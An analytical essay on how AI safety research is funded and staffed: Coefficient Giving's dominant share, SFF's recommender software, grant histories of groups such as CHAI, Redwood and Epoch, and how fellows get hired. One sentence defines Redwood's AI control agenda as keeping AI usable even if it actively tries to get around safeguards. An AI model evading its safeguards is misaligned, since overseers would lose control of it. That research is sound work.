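Around the start of 2025, people in the field usually said that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. Figures for 2024 support this. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year, while SFF gave $41 million, Longview roughly $30 million at most, and the LTFF between $5 million and $6 million. On those numbers, Open Philanthropy's share was about 69%. It would fall below half only if the funders with no 2024 figure gave more than $90 million combined.

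A comparison with climate philanthropy suggests a much lower share. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), donors gave between $9 billion and $15 billion to reduce climate risks in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies AI safety and security received $450 million to $750 million, and $168 million is 22% to 37% of that.

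The two numbers probably differ because they cover different things. The $168 million doesn't appear to include policy work, and the climate comparison probably uses a broad definition of AI safety. Coefficient's own giving in 2025 also depends on what is counted: $157 million from the technical safety team, $351 million including security and fieldbuilding, $409 million in the two funds that Manifund counts, and over $1 billion across all causes. Dividing one of these numbers by a total based on another definition can produce widely varying shares.

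Counting government money lowers Coefficient's share of 2025 funding, probably to between 57% and 61%. This assumes that governments spent roughly $100 million to $150 million that year. They have committed more than that. Britain has committed about $159 million to its AI Security Institute and related research, and its research agency ARIA another $74 million. Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union bring the total to roughly $340 million, but many of these budgets cover several years. If governments had spent the entire $340 million in 2025, Coefficient's share would still have been 45%. Some now argue that governments overtook philanthropists as the field's main funders around 2023, but Coefficient's listed grants for 2025 exceed all these government commitments combined.

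AI companies' spending on safety could lower Coefficient Giving's share much further. The companies don't publish comparable totals, but Coefficient's share of all safety spending in 2025 falls below half once governments and companies together spend $252 million. Coefficient says that safety staff at big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year, and 250 people costing $1 million each would nearly reach that amount. On this broadest definition, Coefficient's share was probably already below half.

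The narrow definition is still better for judging the independence of non-profits. Much of the British institute's budget pays its own staff, and a group that wants to criticise an AI company can hardly count that company's payroll as an alternative to funding from Good Ventures. The broad definition is more useful for an engineer choosing an employer, because a job at a company or a government institute is a real alternative to one that Coefficient pays for.

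Coefficient's 232 listed grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, compared with $390,000 for SFF and $41,000 for projects on Manifund. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200. An organisation that needs $5 million a year therefore has far fewer possible funders than a newcomer who needs $20,000.

### How much one grantee depends on one donor

How concentrated a field's funding is differs from how much each grantee depends on a single donor. Some organisations may get all their money from small gifts even if one donor dominates the field. Every organisation could also rely entirely on one donor in a field where ten donors give equal amounts.

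Dependence is harder to measure, because that requires knowing an organisation's full income as well as a funder's grants. A common estimate from around the start of 2025 was that organisations supported by Good Ventures often got about 80% of their funding from it. If Good Ventures stopped funding such an organisation, the remaining donors would have to give five times as much to keep its budget the same.

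Lists of supporters can make an organisation's funding look more diversified than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters of the research non-profit FAR.AI: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and an industry-backed fund. The announcement doesn't list how much each gave, so Coefficient could have provided a tenth of the money or nine-tenths. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology is itself a Coefficient grantee, so part of its contribution may also have come from Coefficient.

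Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes asking whether another funder could take over as a grantee's majority funder if the main one walked away, a test that doesn't require an exact percentage. Lewars thinks the answer is often no, and recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is weak evidence that organisations changed their plans in anticipation of the funder's reaction, because most organisations ask what their main customer or donor will think, and asking doesn't show that anyone dropped a plan. Lewars also runs a small fund and an advisory business for donors, and declares the conflict of interest.

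Coefficient gave nearly seven times as much as Longview in 2025, so Lewars slightly overstates the gap in claiming that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. The gap is still large enough for many grantees to fail the test, because Longview's whole AI budget for the year would have covered about 15% of Coefficient's.

Coefficient Giving agrees that this concentration is a problem. In 2025 it described itself and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and said that other donors could correct its blind spots. As an example, it admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety work more valuable. AISTOF had been funding such work independently in the meantime. Coefficient Giving has an interest in making this case, since it offers to advise the new donors it is asking for.

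According to Coefficient, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If an organisation won't let Good Ventures provide more than half its budget, each extra dollar from another donor allows Good Ventures to add about a dollar, much like a matching grant. Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches. Coefficient and Good Ventures have a written limit on their support for GiveWell's operations, which they cap at 20% of its operating expenses.

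When other money is scarce, a limit like this leaves an organisation doing less work than it could afford. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, someone who had evaluated grants for SFF named five organisations that could each use another $10 million and asked why Coefficient hadn't given it to them. Muehlhauser didn't discuss particular groups but listed several possible reasons, including that a grantee may be trying to diversify its funding, and money from other funders is harder to get than money from Coefficient.

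Coefficient's rapid expansion, however, tends to concentrate funding. In 2026 it was encouraging its strongest grantees to plan much larger budgets, and it recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Resolution would need more than $160 million from other sources to bring Coefficient's grant below half of its funding. That is nearly a fifth of what Manifund expects all other funders to give in 2026.

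### The arithmetic of diversification

Individual organisations can diversify their funding, but the field as a whole cannot without more money from other donors. If one donor supplies 72% of all the money, grantees get an average of 72% of their money from that donor, weighted by budget size. Any grantee below that average must be offset by another above it.

Suppose a field has $100 million, of which one donor gives $72 million. A hundred small groups with $200,000 each protect themselves by limiting that donor to 20% of their budgets, so they take $4 million from it. The donor's other $68 million goes to the larger organisations, which have $80 million between them. The small groups' limit has therefore raised the larger organisations' dependence on the donor to 85%.

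Other donors would have had to give another $252 million in 2025 to bring Coefficient's share of the field's funding down to half. That would have taken about 5,000 people giving $50,000 each. The effective altruism movement has perhaps 10,000 active members, few of whom can give that much, and they support many other causes. Small donors can make a small organisation independent, but only very rich people, foundations or governments can change the field's total much.

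On the 2026 estimates, the same target is much closer, and other funders would need $148 million more to match Coefficient's $1 billion. That money would make Coefficient's grantees less dependent on Coefficient only if it reached them. If the OpenAI Foundation mostly funds work that Coefficient doesn't, funding across the field would become less concentrated, but Coefficient's grantees would remain as dependent as before.

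Coefficient could also bring its share of funding down to half by giving less. If it had given only as much as all the other funders combined in 2025, the field would have lost $252 million, or 45% of its budget. A grantee can similarly reduce its dependence by shrinking until its other donors provide most of its income. Grant records can't show whether such cuts are worthwhile, because they don't measure how much good the extra money does or how much dependence distorts the work.

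Lewars would rather create new large funders than shrink the existing one, and would choose two organisations of Coefficient's present size over one twice as big. Two funders of similar size would check each other's mistakes, and a grantee rejected by one could apply to the other. But the concentration index can exaggerate the benefit. If Coefficient had split into two equal halves in 2025, the index would have dropped from 0.54 to 0.28, yet grantees would have noticed little difference if both halves had kept the same staff, views and donor.

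Having more funders also gives a bad project more chances to get through. Lewars discusses this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse. When each funder can act alone, a harmful project needs approval from only the most optimistic one. If each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly approving such a project, the chance that at least one of ten will approve it is 40%, assuming they decide independently. But having more funders also helps good projects that most funders misjudge. If each funder has a 20% chance of recognising a project's merit, going from one funder to five independent ones raises its chance of being funded from 20% to 67%.

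Lewars would accept the added risk, and argues that a handful of large professional funders who share their assessments would keep it low. That seems reasonable for most research grants, where a bad choice mainly wastes money, but less convincing for projects that could do serious harm, such as research that speeds up dangerous AI capabilities. Funders who learn of one another's doubts may also all turn down the same unusual project.

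New donors may change these shares more than any reform. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI could eventually give away tens of billions of dollars a year, and if even a small part of that went to AI safety, it would exceed everything in Manifund's table. But Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that "we have basically no idea" how large Coefficient's own part will be. If most of the new donors ask Coefficient where to give, the field will still rely heavily on one organisation's judgement, even with many more wealthy donors.

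## Grant histories: which organisations and research programmes came to exist

Coefficient Giving says that its typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. SFF uses a panel and a piece of software to decide. Many of the organisations that employ AI safety researchers started with grants made in one of these two ways.

### Staff who investigate

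Coefficient's staff investigate a project before recommending a grant. An early example is the $5,555,550 over five years that launched Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) explains the grant in some detail.

Russell already had about $2.1 million from other sources, including the US defence research agency DARPA, but most of it was committed or soon would be. He didn't plan to announce a centre without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy's staff knew of nobody else who would consider providing it soon. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. That decision was months away and competition for the money was strong, so Open Philanthropy went ahead without waiting. Its staff forecast a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending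 at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of their technical advisers.

Open Philanthropy renewed CHAI's grant in 2021 with $11,955,246 over another five years (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, 2021). This raised the yearly amount from $1.1 million to $2.4 million. CHAI invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop in 2026.

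Coefficient has since become much faster at approving grants. In 2026 it approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, twelve days after first speaking with its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, which is easy to verify. Someone without a public record is much harder to assess in twelve days unless the investigator already knows them or knows people who do. Fast decisions therefore tend to favour famous and well-connected people, even if the investigator doesn't intend to.

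### Software that takes turns

In SFF's S-process, a panel of recommenders evaluates applicants, so an applicant doesn't need any one investigator's support. The funders agree on four to twelve recommenders for each round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve can fall or stay level but never rise, because the first dollars should go to the best uses.

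The software then gives each recommender a virtual budget, sized by how much the funders trust that recommender. The recommenders take automated turns, each putting the next $1,000 where it would do the most good according to their curves. The funders can change the final amounts.

Suppose Ruth and Omar are the only recommenders, and each has $300,000 to spend in slices of $100,000. The table shows how much each values an applicant's first slice, second slice and so on. A slice from either recommender moves the applicant one step along both lists.

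| Applicant | Ruth's values | Omar's values |
|---|---|---|
| Testing lab | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Training course | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 1, 0 |
| Theory group | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 1, 0 |

Ruth goes first and gives a slice to the lab, which she values at 10. Omar gives one to the theory group (9). Ruth funds the lab again (8), and Omar funds the theory group again (6). Ruth values a third slice for the lab at 6 and a first slice for the course at 7, so she funds the course. Omar then gives the lab its third slice, his best remaining choice (3). The lab ends up with $300,000, the theory group with $200,000 and the course with $100,000.

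Ruth thinks the theory group is worthless, yet it gets a third of the money. If the software had averaged the two sets of values and spent all $600,000 on the best slices, the theory group would have got $100,000 and the course $200,000. The result would be the same if the funder trusted Ruth more and gave her $500,000 of the total. If Omar weren't on the panel, the theory group would get nothing. A project can get funded with only one enthusiast, as long as the funders choose that person and keep trusting them.

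The 2024 round worked this way for some applicants. The AI Futures Project, which later published the "AI 2027" scenario, got $352,000 from a track with three recommenders and $71,000 from the main track, which had six. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) explains that it also ran a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's curves. The simulated recommender allocated only $1.69 million of the $19 million that the round recommended.

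But enthusiasts who know the same people may not produce much variety. In an early $9.6 million round, most of the money went to organisations with explicit EA branding, although SFF has no formal connection to EA. The software also rewarded applicants for asking for more than they needed. By default, each additional dollar for an applicant counted for less than the one before, falling to zero at the maximum the applicant could use. A group that could use exactly $100,000 therefore struggled to get all of it, while a group with a plausible plan for $400,000 could get $200,000 fairly easily.

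A recommender in the 2026 round made harsher criticisms in *SFF is very suboptimal*. SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took far longer, and the recommender didn't read any application in full. One experienced colleague had entered curves that implied no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and changed them when the recommender objected. Applicants waited five months after the deadline for a decision. SFF's staff replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals, and that its regrantors had approved over $8 million in faster grants that April and May. A second recommender from the same round endorsed the criticisms.

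Even this critic thought SFF's grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and credited SFF with not giving its advisers a lot of power. An applicant to Coefficient can get an answer within weeks but must persuade a particular investigator. SFF is slower and its panel knows less about each applicant, but a project that most experts dismiss has a better chance there.

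### From first grant to present size

Open Philanthropy made its largest early grant for AI policy research, $55 million over five years, to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019. That was about ten times as much per year as CHAI's first grant. CSET compiles data on AI investment and the semiconductor industry for policymakers, researchers and journalists.

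Redwood Research began in Berkeley in 2021, before it had developed the research programme it became known for. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million that year, $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023, and the FTX Future Fund gave another $6.6 million. By 2023, Redwood had developed that programme, called AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if the system is actively trying to get around the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute now also works on AI control, and Coefficient committed to a much larger grant to Redwood in 2026.

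Most of that early money therefore paid for a team to look for a good idea. A funder that insisted on a proven agenda would have turned Redwood down in 2021. Trust in the people probably mattered more than the plan, which supports the case for close ties between funders and researchers. It also means a team the funders didn't know, with equally unformed plans, would have found it much harder to raise $20 million.

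Epoch AI tracks trends in AI and publishes the data. Its donor list, *Funders*, makes its growth unusually easy to follow. Coefficient first gave Epoch AI $1.96 million in June 2022. In October 2026 it gave $22.7 million, which looks like the first third of its $68 million renewal. The list covers gifts of $70,000 or more, and those with stated amounts total about $50.1 million. Coefficient gave $47.8 million of that, or 96%.

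Epoch also earns money from contracts with AI companies, governments and others, mostly for undisclosed amounts, so Coefficient's share of its total income is lower. But other donors have given Epoch only about $2.2 million in more than four years. Epoch is now roughly tripling its capacity, and most of the new positions will depend on one funder renewing its support.

Resolution is the most extreme case. Its founders came from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a small non-profit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to AI safety. Timaeus started with about $140,000, and SFF recommended $343,000 for it in 2024. In 2026 its researchers joined Resolution, which has $108 million guaranteed and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient is the only funder so far and confirmed the grant six weeks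 after the first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, many of them in Berkeley. It wants experienced researchers and doesn't plan to train people who still need a lot of mentoring. It admits that it may take senior staff from groups that do this training. To avoid becoming a single school of thought, it will let each research director choose their direction, culture and hires. Its founders stayed out of AI companies partly because they think safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, and partly so that they can speak up if alignment proves very hard. No AI company will control them, but they will depend heavily on one donor's adviser.

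### From choosing to commissioning

A funder that only chooses among applicants can't fund work that nobody has proposed. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2025) argued that a lack of promising applications had become the main problem, and that it left most activities that would help without a significant project. His examples included policy work in neglected countries, better written specifications of how AI models should behave, and security software for AI developers.

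The following September, Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. It came with a list of initiatives Coefficient wanted to exist, along with talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who referred a successful founder. Coefficient now sees it as part of its job to help create organisations that it thinks should exist but don't.

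Tailwind offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. Promising candidates submit a proposal, then have a short pitch meeting and get a decision soon afterwards. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, not everyone will get a reply, and software filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

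When a funder commissions work, it starts selecting ideas before anyone applies. People looking for $2 million will start from the funder's published list, and some won't develop the idea they would otherwise have had. Researchers who apply with their own proposals have at least written down what they think is important. Coefficient does invite unlisted ideas and expects the best founders to have strong opinions of their own, but a founder with an unlisted idea must still persuade the people who wrote the list.

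EA Funds takes the opposite approach with its Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications from anyone at any time. It expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. Both approaches are reasonable, since open applications can reveal gaps nobody had noticed, while a list helps fill the obvious ones. But the fund has much less money, an estimated $4 million in 2026, which would pay for two of Tailwind's cheapest launches.

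### Which work got the money

The largest recorded category of spending is field-building, which covers training, fellowships, funds and other support for the field as a whole. It accounts for $326 million of about $764 million in itemised grants between 2005 and mid-2026. Some of this is government money, including the budget that set up Britain's institute. Even without all $159 million recorded for that institute, field-building would total $167 million, compared with $97 million for evaluations, which test what AI models can do and whether they are safe.

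These categories are crude. The $764 million consists of only 79 entries, and SFF's money appears as annual totals rather than as grants to particular groups. General support for a research organisation may also not be listed under any research topic.

Itemised grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, total only about $1 million. That figure is certainly an undercount. SFF's 2024 round alone recommended $550,000 for Timaeus, Decode Research and Simplex, three groups whose work is at least partly interpretability. Even several times $1 million would be little for a topic on which researchers published about 660 papers in 2025, up from about 70 in 2021.

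AI companies paid for much of the best-known interpretability research. They own the most advanced models, have the computing power to study them and can use the results. In 2026, for example, Anthropic published a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text, which it had used to check a model before release. Investors have also put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Donors had good reason to spend elsewhere, but as a result many interpretability researchers depend on a company instead of a philanthropist.

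There were no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024. Nearly all of the $97 million for evaluations came in 2024 and 2025. Governments supplied 79% of it, though some of that money is from budgets covering several years. Philanthropists had supported evaluators earlier through general grants, so the increase partly reflects how donors labelled their money.

Donors' politics also left gaps in funding. In 2025, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that some conservative groups might do influential work on AI policy but be a poor fit for Good Ventures, and it offered to find other donors for projects that Good Ventures declined.

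### Why agent foundations declined

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, including how they should make decisions and reason under uncertainty. MIRI made it its main focus in 2013, hoping to understand such an agent before anyone built one. Less of this work was done after 2021, and in 2024 MIRI turned from research to communications and policy. Either funders lost interest, or people concluded from large language models that a theory of ideal agents explained too little about the systems companies were building.

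If lack of money was the main cause, there should be researchers who want to do this work and can't get paid for it. There are some signs of this. Manifund reports that the first round of the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports neighbouring work on how to build an AI that accepts correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. In SFF's 2024 round, a theory project called Eisenstat Research Directions got $103,000 from a single three-person track and nothing from the main track. But a new fund attracts many weak applications, so a low success rate doesn't show how many good ones it turned away.

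Recorded grants for agent foundations were large relative to the number of papers it produced, whereas those for interpretability were small. This comparison isn't very reliable, because researchers rarely used the term "agent foundations" in papers until recently, so keyword searches miss older work. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that funders gave too little money to a productive field.

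If language models changed the evidence, interest in theory should return when they change it again, and that seems to be happening. Resolution lists agent foundations among the areas it may work on. Its founders argue that theory deserves a large investment now because the best models can make real progress on it, and Coefficient agreed to pay. But agent foundations is one of many areas on Resolution's list, and most of the founding team specialise in other kinds of theory.

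Language models therefore seem the better explanation for the decline, but the funders still bear some responsibility. They drew their own conclusions from the same evidence everyone else saw, and there were so few of them that those conclusions largely decided whether anyone who still believed in the older programme in 2021 could test that view. In a field with many donors, such a researcher could have looked for one who agreed.

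### Applicants who were turned down

Histories of successful grants leave out the organisations that never got going. Coordinal Research planned to build tools that would speed up human safety researchers and eventually automate some of their work. One of its founders came out of the MATS training programme in late 2024 and spent much of the first half of 2025 applying for grants without success, while living on savings and paying for computing.

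A contact at a shared office reintroduced the two founders to a funder who had already turned them both down. After an email that took three hours to write, the funder invested $125,000. More than half would go on computing and contractors, and the rest would cover two Bay Area salaries for at most six months. One of the founders later concluded that a grant too small for the job can do more harm than good, because it keeps people trying without letting them succeed.

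Talks with Coefficient began in December 2025. Coefficient asked for a budget, and the founder proposed $1 million for a year. Coefficient declined in April 2026, citing too little research experience. The founder shut the project down and blamed an ecosystem with "effectively one big funder", in which non-profits need research credentials and ideas that people already agree on.

The founder also acknowledged other causes. The project had tried to do too much, two partnerships with co-founders had ended, and a friend who tested the app couldn't work out how to use it. AI companies had also built some of the same tools faster. Coefficient may well have been right to refuse. But the case shows how much depended on chance and contacts, since the only substantial money came through someone the founders happened to meet at work.

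Arkose offered one-to-one calls to machine learning professionals interested in AI safety and spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported that 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement, although only about half of participants gave feedback right after the call. Arkose applied to every major funder of this kind of work, got "little to no feedback" and closed.

Ten independent funders might also have turned down Coordinal or Arkose, but the founders would have learned much more from ten refusals with reasons than from a few refusals and some silence. When most of the money depends on a handful of advisers with too little time, a rejected applicant can't easily tell whether the idea was bad or the advisers misjudged it.

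### Whether anyone else would have paid

The best defence of these donors is that they paid for work when no university or government would. CHAI is the clearest example, since the only other large grant it might have received was an uncertain National Science Foundation award. Coefficient also points out that companies have little commercial reason to produce the kind of public data Epoch publishes. Redwood spent about two years and some $20 million before it had a settled agenda, which few public research agencies would have accepted.

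Public money sometimes followed private money. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of a $20 million National Science Foundation programme on safe machine learning, and government researchers took up Redwood's work on AI control. A donor who shows that a subject is worth studying can attract far more money than they gave. But Coefficient chooses which of its successes to publicise, and governments might have started to fund AI safety after ChatGPT even without earlier philanthropy.

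The defence works less well for recent grants. When Coefficient funded Resolution, UK AISI was already running the Alignment Project, which by the institute's account had announced £27 million in total support and its first 60 grants. Some of Resolution's founders had run that project, so Coefficient was hiring a government's researchers to work on a problem that the government was already paying them to solve. Coefficient can still say that it offered nearly five times as much money as the Alignment Project and took only six weeks to decide.

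## Surveys and placement records: how people got jobs

Resolution and many other organisations that AI safety donors support want researchers who need little mentoring, so newcomers have to learn the work elsewhere and find someone who will vouch for them. Surveys and application records show that people with contacts in the field get in more often. These sources can't fully explain why, because people with contacts may also be better at the work.

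### The usual route

Researchers usually start with an online course such as BlueDot's. They then apply for a fellowship lasting a few months, supervised by an established researcher who can later write them a reference. Some fellows then work from a shared office, where they meet possible employers, before they find a permanent job. People who already have a research record often skip some of these steps.

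Fellowships are probably the most selective step into the field. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of published material on hiring and estimated that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but still expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026. MATS, the best-known programme, had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*. An unsuccessful application to an earlier MATS round took 22 hours of work and required two references, according to yeedrag (2025) in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*.

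Donors pay for most of this training. Manifund reports that BlueDot has raised $71 million, including its grant from Coefficient. MATS says it needs donations from Coefficient, SFF and Longview to run its programmes. In autumn 2026, each MATS fellow got $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere. MATS doesn't pay them, so their employers in effect pay for the supervision. Those employers also get to see a possible recruit work for ten weeks.

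Constellation has advertised a full-time job in Berkeley matching people with employers, at a likely salary of $130,000 to $200,000. The listing, *Talent Mobilization Lead*, describes the job as finding people through "networks, programs, and referrals" and arranging "warm handoffs to hiring organizations".

When the job is at a non-profit, the donors who paid for the training often pay the salary too, so their tastes can affect both who gets trained and who gets hired. MATS also selects its mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors wanted 223 fellows between them, but MATS had about 80 places. It chose mentors using the opinions of experts in the field, and tried to draw on a range of views. A newcomer can get a MATS reference only from someone whose research those experts already think well of.

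### Why employers rely on references

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They reported that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with the person, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. They gave this more weight than qualifications, interviews or even publications.

Their main reason was a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation with money to hire may have nobody free to train the recruit. A bad hire also wastes time that the organisation can't easily replace. Ordinary academic references don't help much, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A reference from an AI safety researcher is more useful to employers who know how that researcher has judged other people.

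Some of the work is also sensitive. Staff may test unreleased models or handle confidential conversations with officials, and a candidate's discretion is hard to judge in an interview. This is a better reason to hire from inside the community for some jobs than for others. Żurek reports that organisations hire finance and legal staff from outside it, but usually look inside it for people to run programmes.

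Teichman's report gives impressions rather than counts, and MATS chose which organisations to approach. MATS also supplies the kind of reference that the interviewees valued, so it benefits if readers believe the interviewees. But the explanation is plausible, and it doesn't assume that employers are doing favours for friends.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from the EA movement, got more encouraging answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reported that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background for many jobs. That advice excluded technical research, the main subject of Teichman's interviews, so the two surveys conflict less than they seem to.

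Barnes's respondents strongly advised people to publish their work. They also recommended events, especially in Washington and at organisations that host them. Someone in Nairobi with no contacts in the field can publish a project as easily as someone in Berkeley, but will find it much harder to attend events. Barnes doesn't say how many respondents gave each answer, and 80,000 Hours wants its readers to apply for jobs, which may have influenced the summary.

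### What a referral advantage looks like

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs in a small field. Of these, 200 are insiders who know someone there, and 800 are outsiders. Employers hire 10% of the insiders and 2% of the outsiders, which comes to 20 insiders and 16 outsiders. Insiders are 20% of the applicants and get 56% of the jobs.

These numbers could come from a fair process. If 10% of insiders and only 2% of outsiders can do the work, employers have hired every suitable person. But if 10% of both groups can do it, there were 80 suitable outsiders and employers missed 64 of them. Everyone they hired is good in either case, so an employer that looks only at its own staff will be satisfied with its methods and won't know how many good people it turned away.

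MATS (2026) released an unusually detailed, unsigned analysis of its own admissions that helps to separate these cases. At the last stage, mentors rank the applicants they would take. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation with everyone else.

| Applicants, summer 2026 | Number | Ranked by a mentor | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
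| With an AI safety referee | 250 | 49 | 19.6% |
| Without one | 1,953 | 140 | 7.2% |
| Without one, but with some other referee | 1,541 | 137 | 8.9% |

Applicants with an AI safety referee were 11% of the total and 26% of those that mentors ranked. The third row matters because MATS asks for references only after its first screen, which means many of the weakest applicants never supplied any. Leaving them out shrinks the gap, but applicants with an AI safety referee still did more than twice as well.

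Direct acquaintance seems to have helped one small group much more. Fourteen applicants who failed MATS's central screen were trainees of Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher and MATS mentor. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, 57% of them still ended up on a mentor's list, mostly through Nanda's separate selection process. This could be due to favouritism, or Nanda could have seen good work that didn't come across on a form.

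In MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, mentors rated outsiders slightly lower than insiders. Among 86 fellows from the previous cohort, the 32 with an AI safety referee averaged 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. If mentors had held outsiders to a higher standard when selecting fellows, the outsiders who got in should tend to have done better than the insiders.

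That is weak evidence that the references reflect real ability. The sample is small, and mentors who prefer people from their own circle may also rate them more highly. The reference also did not improve the prediction once MATS controlled for reviewers' scores of each application. Reviewers who read the whole application could apparently have learned as much without knowing who the referee was.

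But nothing in the applications predicted performance well. Across three cohorts, they explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. So it's reasonable for employers to want someone they or a colleague have seen at work, though this disadvantages capable people whom nobody in the field has seen.

### Where the fellows went

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety and that 10% have founded organisations in the field. Żurek, who cites these figures, doubts that other fellowships do much better and thinks that short or remote ones may do worse.

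An earlier MATS survey, from 2024, found 78% of respondents in alignment work, but only 49% had a job or internship, while the other 29% were doing research independently. Some independent researchers prefer to work that way, while others are between grants. The 72 respondents were only 46% of the alumni, so the share of all alumni in alignment work could be anywhere from about 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to about 90%, if they had all stayed.

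A placement rate also can't show how many people would have found jobs in the field without the programme. Fellowships choose applicants who are already able and keen, and some rejected applicants find jobs by another route. None of 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS and BlueDot, had published a comparison between its participants and the applicants it rejected. MATS and similar programmes could make this comparison fairly easily by checking what happened to applicants who narrowly missed a place.

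In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS alumni named the ways in which the programme had helped them:

| Benefit | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A mentor's reference | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

MATS alumni named skills more often than any other single item, but MATS concludes in its commentary that they mainly credited connections and credentials, and skills less often. That holds only if mentions of the CV, connections and the reference are added together, which gives 75, and the same person may account for several of those. The categories also overlap, since a good reference partly reflects skill. Because alumni chose whether to answer, the survey probably overrepresents people for whom the programme worked.

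### Experiments on weak ties

These surveys can't show whether a contact causes someone to get a job. Close friends often share skills, interests and a city, so two of them may join the same company for reasons unrelated to their friendship. LinkedIn avoided this problem by randomly varying which new contacts it recommended to more than 20 million members. Some versions of its software recommended more people with whom the member had little in common, and others more people from the member's own circle.

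The first experiment, in 2015, covered over 4 million people. The second, in 2019, covered more than 16 million, who made about 2 billion new connections and found 600,000 new jobs. LinkedIn counted a contact as a possible source of a job if the member joined the contact's employer at least a year after the two connected and at least a year after the contact started working there.

One measure of the strength of a tie was the fraction of two connected people's other contacts that they had in common. If they have D₁ and D₂ contacts and share M of them, the strength is M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2). Two people with 500 contacts each who share 10 score about 1%. Two members of a close-knit group of 40 who each know 30 of the others and share 25 contacts score 76%.

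In the randomised comparison, weaker ties were better for finding jobs, although simple correlations had suggested the opposite. Adding a tie helped most when the two people shared a moderate number of contacts, and the benefit fell beyond about ten. When LinkedIn measured strength by how often people exchanged messages, the weakest ties were the most useful. Any single new tie had well under a 1% chance of leading to a job.

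Weak ties also led to more job applications than strong ones in industries that use a lot of software or are well suited to AI. LinkedIn could measure only applications for this comparison, because too little time had passed to see who got the jobs.

AI safety has many jobs of that kind, and many people in its Berkeley core have strong ties to one another. Two people at the centre may well share far more than ten contacts, although co-authorship records are better evidence of this than anecdotes. If the LinkedIn result carries over, introducing them would do little for either one's career. Introducing someone at the centre to someone at the edge would help more, and a fellowship makes many such introductions at once.

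The result probably applies only partly to AI safety. Weak ties are thought to help mainly by bringing news that a person's friends don't have. In AI safety that news is already public, since 80,000 Hours lists more than 300 vacancies on its job board. Outsiders lack someone an employer trusts to vouch for them, and a new LinkedIn contact can't replace a mentor who has watched them work for ten weeks.

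The experiments are a reason to be cautious about employers' own accounts. An employer whose best staff came through close colleagues may conclude that close colleagues are the best way to find staff, but the same kind of correlation turned out to be misleading on LinkedIn.

### Leaving a job

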